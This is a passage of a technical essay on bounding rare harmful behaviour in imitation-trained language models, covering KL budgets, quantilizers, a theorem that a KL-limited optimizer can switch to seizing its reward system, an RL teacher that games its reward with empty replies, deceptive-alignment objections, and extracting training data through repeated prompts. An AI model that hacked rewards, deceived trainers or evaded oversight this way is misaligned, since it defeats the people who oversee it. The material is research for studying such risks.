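Best-of-n and quantilizers limit the max divergence, so no event becomes more than n or 1/q times as likely, respectively. A KL budget, by contrast, allows an enormous increase for one event as long as the average log probability ratio stays small. Reporting only a trained model's KL divergence therefore gives little information about its rarest behaviors.

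The milder limits apply to each choice separately, so they multiply over a sequence of choices. If a program picks the better of two candidates at each of 20 tokens, a string can become up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. To avoid this multiplication, the program should choose between whole replies or, for an agent, between whole attempts at the task.

### Why a Bayesian imitator constrains an optimizer so little

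The examples so far assume a value for p, but in a situation no demonstrator faced, p depends on how the imitator generalizes. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much protection a KL budget gives when the base model is an ideal learner that imitates trusted people.

An optimized model can be far from the trusted people in KL divergence even if both have a small divergence from the model that imitates those people. Suppose the people never make threats, the imitator makes them with probability 10⁻⁶, and the optimized model makes them 41% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator, which log loss minimizes, is only 10⁻⁶ nats, and the optimized model's divergence from the imitator is only about 5 nats. But the optimized model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it makes threats and they never do.

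The ideal learner in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is a Bayesian mixture of every predictor a computer program can express. A predictor whose program is n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. The learner watches trusted people act for a while and then serves as the base model for an agent that maximizes some utility function. They assume this function is imperfect enough that a policy with nearly the highest possible utility would be unacceptable. For example, an agent might get nearly maximal reward forever by taking control of the system that assigns its rewards.

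The proof concerns the first occurrence of some event that the data don't contain, such as the first message of a new year. For every predictor in the mixture, Cohen and colleagues construct a second one that behaves identically until the event and then follows a nearly optimal policy for the agent's utility function. Its program adds to the original only a description of the event, a description of the utility function, one number for the policy search, and a short fixed piece of code. If these additions take Δ bits in total, the second predictor has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original.

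Both predictors have made the same predictions because the event hasn't happened yet, so no amount of data has favored either one. When the event occurs, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the mixture therefore predicts that the trusted people will start maximizing the agent's utility. An optimizer can switch to that policy with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, which is the KL divergence from conditioning on an event of probability 2^(−Δ).

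If the additions take 100 bits, the share is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the agent needs a total of 69 nats for the rest of its run. An agent allowed 0.001 nats per token would accumulate that within 69,000 tokens. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 would add 4.6 nats, so the agent would have to wait about 4,600 more tokens.

None of the terms in the bound measures how well the trusted people behaved, so excluding the worst of them wouldn't improve it. More training data hardly helps either. As more simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that hasn't occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

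### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and they trained a second copy with reinforcement learning to play a teacher. A separate program scored the positivity of each student reply, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the teacher had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original Mixtral for the whole conversation.

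The teacher learned to send empty replies, which tended to make the student's replies empty too. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once the transcript contained several empty turns, the original model also predicted more of them. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewarded turns. A limit of 10 nats was not enough for that switch, and the teacher sent empty replies less consistently.

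When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total KL budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence rather than the KL divergence per token.

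A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with probability 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations, so they infer that the trained teacher is farther from human behavior than from Mixtral. They didn't measure how often this happens. Mixtral also learned from general text rather than a collection of lessons, and formatting errors could make transcripts with blank turns common in that text. If so, Mixtral may have imitated its data accurately.

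The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. It also does not test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on nearly optimal policies being simple to describe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

### Objections and later work

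The most obvious objection is that no real model is a mixture of all computer programs. Cohen and colleagues answer that this learner is an idealization of careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem that affects it should worry anyone whose models are becoming more like it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that a given language model has the problem. A network that generalizes less open-mindedly might assign the switch to reward-seeking a probability far below 2^(−Δ), or slightly above it.

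A second weakness is that the theorem proves only that there is a policy with high utility and low KL divergence from the base model. Training still has to find it, and an agent may never sample the first steps of a complicated plan. There is some evidence that optimizers drift in this direction. According to Cohen and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training against an imperfect reward first improves results and then worsens them as the KL divergence from the base model grows.

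Replacing KL divergence with total variation would not help. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, a model could take an action with 10% probability even if the base model were a perfect imitator that gave it exactly zero. A KL limit would at least keep that probability at zero.

Limiting the max divergence looks more promising against the theorem. A quantilizer with q = 1% that makes a single choice for its entire lifetime could raise the share of 8 × 10⁻³¹ only to about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. This is hard to implement, because the program would have to rank complete plans before acting. If it chose each action separately, the limit would grow a hundredfold per action and would exclude nothing after 16 actions.

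Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version of the argument at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They propose replacing the ideal imitator with the cautious learner that asks its demonstrator for help, but they say that nobody yet knows how to approximate that learner efficiently.

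## What a bound of the form "humans minus the worst" can claim

The theorem about optimizers concerns agents that maximize a reward while staying close to an imitator. Two of the same researchers think an imitator is much safer when nobody optimizes it. Cohen and Hutter argue in four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
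3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that an advanced imitator very likely would not cause extinction. They argue that training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a story that is plausible at every step. They don't extend this confidence to agents trained to plan over long periods as competently as possible, and they suggest that regulators treat the two kinds of system differently.

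The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is weak protection against a failure that needs to happen only once. Suppose a judge sees one output, which is equally likely to come from a human or from the model. The judge can be right with probability at most one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the model differs from a human in only one output in a million, the judge is right at most 50.00005% of the time.

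Random errors of that size don't threaten the conclusion, though, because taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent actions. The errors would need a common cause to produce such a series, and several of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are based on a possible common cause.

### Objections about behavior no human has shown

One objection, adapted from a 2019 paper on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns a network with a goal-directed part that predicts humans accurately during training, so that training does not change it, and pursues its own goal after release. Such a network's log loss would look normal. Cohen and Hutter reply that training favors this part only for making accurate predictions, so it has no reason to believe that the world continues after the current computation, or that there will be a later release in which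 it could act.

They also reply that the deceptive part's only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that computes what a human would do. A constant could do that job, so training would probably repurpose the deceptive part's parameters for something more useful. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because a network that reuses the same weights in several places could mix the deceptive part with the imitating part.

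Paul Christiano's objection, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon argument, concerns predictors that consider many explanations of their data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in a simulated world are broadcasting the data and will later insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. Since the mistakes haven't happened yet, the data can't be evidence against this explanation. Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct.

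Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation, without the beings, fits equally well. If the beings choose which world to broadcast from some distribution over important worlds, a predictor could suppose that the data come directly from that distribution. This makes the explanation with the beings unlikely but doesn't eliminate it. If describing the beings took 50 extra bits, for example, that explanation would get about 10⁻¹⁵ times the weight of the simpler one.

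David Krueger objects that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all its data at once. A model that copies humans in most situations but switches to optimal planning in a few would be needlessly complicated, and no human has ever planned optimally in the sense of seizing the world to ensure success. After a deletion, however, some situations have no data at all, such as the negotiations with ransomware victims. In those situations, the reply depends entirely on it being simpler for the imitator to behave as it does elsewhere.

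The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if someone arranged it. Even then, the imitator would be copying a human author, and no human author knows a plan that would take over the real world, so the story would only vaguely describe its characters conquering a fictional one.

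### From all humans to those who remain

Cohen and Hutter don't discuss deleting demonstrators, so "humans minus the worst" is an extension of their argument. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues come close to it in their paper on optimizers. They write that if the demonstrators never attempt some act X, and if someone could build a faithful version of the learner that asks for help, then limiting an agent's KL divergence from that learner could prevent it from doing X. Deleting the worst demonstrators is an attempt to meet the first condition.

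The extension weakens several steps of the original argument. We know from public history that no human has ever controlled humanity, but we can only infer from a sample that no remaining demonstrator would ever threaten a debtor, and people who rarely make threats can pass unnoticed. An imitator that threatens someone is also a good imitation of some humans. It is a poor imitation only of the filtered population, so a judge who knows humans in general would see nothing odd.

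The reply to Branwen also fails for ordinary wrongdoing, because a novelist can write a convincing blackmailer.

Deletion could help most directly with the second premise, that very few humans would accept extinction, because a developer could try to delete the data from those few. But none of them has ever controlled humanity, so the data contain at most their statements about what they would do.

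Whether the extended claim holds depends on its exact form. In the table, P′ is the filtered population, M is a model trained on a sample from it, and E is a behavior.

| Reading | Claim |
|---|---|
| Possibility | If P′(E) = 0, then M(E) = 0 |
| Average closeness | KL(P′‖M) is at most d |
| Ratio | M(E) is at most c × P′(E), for every E |
| Measured rate | M(E) is at most r with 95% confidence, for one chosen E |

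The possibility reading is false for softmax models. They give positive probability to every string, so deleting people from the training data doesn't make the behaviors that only those people showed impossible. Truncation and blocklists do set some probabilities to zero, but not for the same strings that have zero probability in the filtered population.

### Average closeness

Training on log loss lowers KL(P′‖M), so average closeness is the reading nearest to what developers already do. It does limit the model's off-support mass. Let S be the support of P′, and let m be the total probability that M gives to outputs outside S. Then

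−KL(P′‖M) = Σ P′(y) ln(M(y)/P′(y)) ≤ ln Σ M(y) = ln(1 − m)

where both sums run over the outputs in S. The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Rearranging gives

m ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)

In the example of the late borrower, the divergence of 0.011 nats gives a limit of 1.1%, and the true off-support mass is 1%.

The limit soon becomes useless as outputs get longer, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token. The table assumes 0.01 nats per token.

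| Length in tokens | Total KL | Limit on off-support mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 nat | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 99.995% |

At 1,000 tokens the limit excludes almost nothing. A model can reach it by assigning about 1% of its probability at every step to tokens that the population would never use there. Only about one in 22,000 of its 1,000-token texts would then contain no such token. Guaranteeing an off-support mass of at most one in a million at this length would require a divergence below 10⁻⁹ nats per token.

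Most of this mass would probably go to harmless oddities such as misspellings, but the inequality doesn't distinguish a misspelling from a threat.

A developer can't measure the divergence either. The log loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the population, and nobody knows the entropy of human writing to within 0.01 nats per token. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar difficulty. A log-probability score makes it hard to tell that an imitator is doing badly in absolute terms. A judge trained to tell the imitator from a human can catch some of these failures, such as an unsolved Sudoku puzzle when humans always solve theirs. But the imitator could hide messages in its pictures that no judge can detect.

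Deletion adds little to a guarantee of this kind. The limits below come from the formula for the minimum KL divergence needed to change an event's probability, with the model's rate as the starting point and the population's rate as the target. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per reply, the model could threaten in up to 1.8% of replies when the population's rate is 0.30%, and in up to 1.4% when deletion has cut that rate to 0.10%. Even if deletion brings the rate to exactly zero, the limit is still 1.0%, a drop of less than half, because most of the limit comes from the model's imperfect imitation. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of the model's error falls on threats.

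### Ratio bounds and copyright

A ratio bound is much stronger, because it covers every behavior separately, however rare. A softmax model can't satisfy it relative to the filtered population P′, because no finite c is large enough for behaviors that have zero probability under P′. The bound becomes possible relative to another model.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, define such a bound, called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, they take a reference model that never trained on C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every C, prompt x and output y, p(y | x) is at most 2^k times the reference model's probability. Adding up the outputs in any event E gives

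p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × reference(E | x)

Vyas and colleagues also consider a version that limits only the KL divergence. It requires the extra assumption that the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its average.

Near access-freeness suits copyright because a model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to write it by accident. If the reference model's probability is 2⁻³⁰⁰, the limit is still only 2⁻²⁹⁰ with k = 10. Threats are short and have many wordings, so the reference model writes them much more often. If it writes one in 0.1% of replies, the limit is 0.8% with k = 3, but with k = 10 it is above 100% and excludes nothing.

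Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data into two halves so that each copyrighted work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Before rescaling, these lower probabilities sum to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so no output becomes more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as it is under either model.

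For example, suppose two models each output their own memorized poem half the time and otherwise sample from the same distribution of ordinary text. Each poem has probability zero under one of the models, so the lower of its two probabilities is zero and the combined model never outputs it. The ordinary text keeps a total probability of one half, which rescaling doubles to one.

Computing the minimum over all possible texts is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues instead sample outputs from an ordinary model. They keep an output only if the log ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under each reference model is at most k bits. If half the samples are rejected, the guarantee weakens to k + 1 bits.

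The same construction could limit a single demonstrator's influence without removing anyone from the training data. If a developer puts everything Carl wrote into one half, the combined model is at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely to threaten as a model trained without his messages. If TV is 0.2, that factor is 1.25.

The method doesn't help against a behavior found in both halves of the data, because both models assign it probability and so does the minimum. The developer could put all the blackmailers in the same half, but would first have to identify them. Once they were identified, deleting their data would give the model trained on everyone else, with a factor of 1 instead of 1.25.

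### How a ratio bound can hold and still fail

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-freeness doesn't prevent copying. He is a different author from Michael Cohen, who wrote the imitation papers with Hutter.

One of his proofs exploits the rescaling step. Suppose a training method builds a lookup table, so that a model which has trained on a book recites it whenever a user describes the book's ideas. The model that trained on the book gives it probability 1. The other model gives it perhaps 10⁻³⁰. The minimum is then 10⁻³⁰ for the book and zero for everything else, and rescaling raises the book's probability to 1. The ratio bound still holds, but with a factor of 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. Cohen gives the example of a user who asks for rhyming advice about proceeding in life and facing fear, and receives the full text of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

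A lookup table is an artificial training method, but a milder form of the failure could occur whenever the two halves of the data contain very different information about a prompt. If a subject appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half has little basis for its probabilities on that subject, and the bound is weakest there.

Cohen's other proof shows that even a small, fixed k does not protect the training data over many prompts. Suppose the reference model answers every prompt by tossing a fair coin. A model with k = 0.01 can give one side a probability of 50.35%, and the choice of side can encode one bit of its training data. A user who repeats the prompt about 112,000 times can identify the bit with 99% confidence. Cohen proves that a user can recover the whole training set this way, with a number of prompts that grows only polynomially with the length of the training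 set and 1/k.

How much the bound helps with safety depends on whether the harm lies in one reply or is spread over many. If a single reply counts as a threat, the bound applies to each prompt, so the expected number of threats is at most 2^k times what the reference model would produce on the same prompts. But the bound does little to stop a user from piecing together dangerous instructions from thousands of individually harmless replies.

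A ratio bound also permits whatever the reference model would do. If a prompt contains a poem and asks for a copy, the reference model copies it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor isn't to blame for what a person pastes into it. But a model that threatens people whenever a prompt includes examples of threats would also satisfy the bound if the reference model did the same. Cohen cites a legal objection by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The objection applies to threats too, since the victim is no better off for learning that the model would have made the threat without Carl's data.

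Cohen proposes comparing whole interactions instead of single outputs. If a user would copy with probability at most β when using a model trained without the work, they must copy with probability at most κ when using the real one. He proves that differentially private training achieves this, with κ roughly e^ε × β × N, where N is the number of copyrighted works the training data draw on. At ε = 5 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. The proof requires that at most one training example derives from any protected work. Novels might meet that condition, but it has no counterpart for threats, which thousands of people write independently.

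### An imitator that asks for help

The cautious learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also takes the minimum of several models' probabilities, but it doesn't rescale, so when the models disagree it asks the demonstrator instead of answering confidently.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda define the leading candidates with a parameter α. The learner ranks its candidate models by how well they have predicted the demonstrator, weighted by their prior probability. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates and makes the learner more cautious. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

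- The list of candidates includes the demonstrator's true policy, with some prior weight w.
- The developer sets α well below w. The chance that the learner ever drops the true policy is then at most α/w.
- The environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

Earlier theories of imitation also assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. This one doesn't, so it covers mistakes that nobody can undo.

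As long as the true policy stays among the leading candidates, the learner's own probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's. If the learner asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator's answers add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. Each step can therefore make an event at most 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over the task. An event with probability zero under the demonstrator still has probability zero. If the values of θ add up to 5, an event can become at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely.

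Cohen and colleagues can limit θ only on average, and a very rare event might coincide with an unusually long run of questions. Their general theorem is therefore far weaker than the product suggests. Rearranging it shows that the learner's probability of a bad event is guaranteed to stay below δ only if the demonstrator's probability is below

δ × e^(−(t²s/δ)^(1/3)), where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³

Here t is the number of steps and A is the number of possible actions. In a very favorable case, the learner has two actions, gives the true policy a prior weight of one half, uses α = 0.05 and acts for 100 steps. The bound then guarantees that the learner's probability of an event is below 1% only if the demonstrator's probability of it is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁶. Even then, the learner has a separate chance of up to 10% of dropping the true policy.

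An event that the demonstrator never causes keeps a probability of exactly zero, apart from that same 10%. Deletion therefore matters more for this learner than for any other model discussed here. If only the worst demonstrators ever made threats, the theorem guarantees nothing about threats before those demonstrators are deleted and gives a strong guarantee afterward. If deletion only lowers the rate of threats to one in a billion, the theorem still guarantees nothing about them.

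The person who answers the learner's questions also has to belong to the filtered population. Even if a developer removes every blackmailer from the recorded data, a blackmailer could still answer when the learner asks for help.

The theorem on questions is also loose. It bounds the expected sum of θ³ over all time by s. In the favorable case s is 960,000, which would allow the learner to ask on 10% of 960 million steps.

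The researchers' small simulation did much better. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, choosing at random whether each restaurant should have, say, a Michelin star or many vegetarian dishes. The learner had about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. For one recommendation, the leading candidates gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the learner used 0.11. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

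The simulation satisfies all the assumptions by design, since the true demonstrator is one of the candidates. When the demonstrator is a real person, including them among the candidates is often infeasible. Cohen and colleagues hope that a good enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it. They also offer no general guidance on estimating w, which the developer needs to choose α.

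Computation is another obstacle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a handful of separately trained models might stand in for the leading candidates, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Models trained on the same filtered data could easily share a mistake, and then the minimum would contain it too. If the candidates agree on nothing, the learner has to stop and wait for a person.

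### A measured rate

A developer can also test the model directly and leave the population out of the claim. As with a behavior missing from a training sample, zero cases in n independent replies give an upper limit of about 3/n on the behavior's rate, with 95% confidence. One case raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer tests for 20 behaviors and wants all 20 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, zero cases of each give a limit of about 6/n on each rate.

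The calculation requires no assumption about how the model learned, and it also applies to an unfiltered model. It does require a judge that recognizes the behavior and test prompts drawn from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If the judge misses one threat in five, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Rates can differ enormously between paraphrases of one question, so a limit measured on one set of wordings may be badly wrong for another. The limit does not cover someone who deliberately searches for a bad prompt.

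Deletion can make a model much more likely to pass a test, but it doesn't change what passing proves. To claim that a model makes threats in at most one in a million replies, a developer needs three million replies without a threat. A model whose true rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing. If deletion lowers its rate to one in 100 million, the chance is 97%.

A developer can also combine a measured rate with a ratio bound. Best-of-n sampling makes any behavior at most n times as likely, so a developer who has established a limit of one in a million for a model can claim a limit of 16 in a million for the best of 16 replies, provided the prompts come from the same distribution. A KL budget gives no such multiplier, so the developer has to test the model again after training it further under one.
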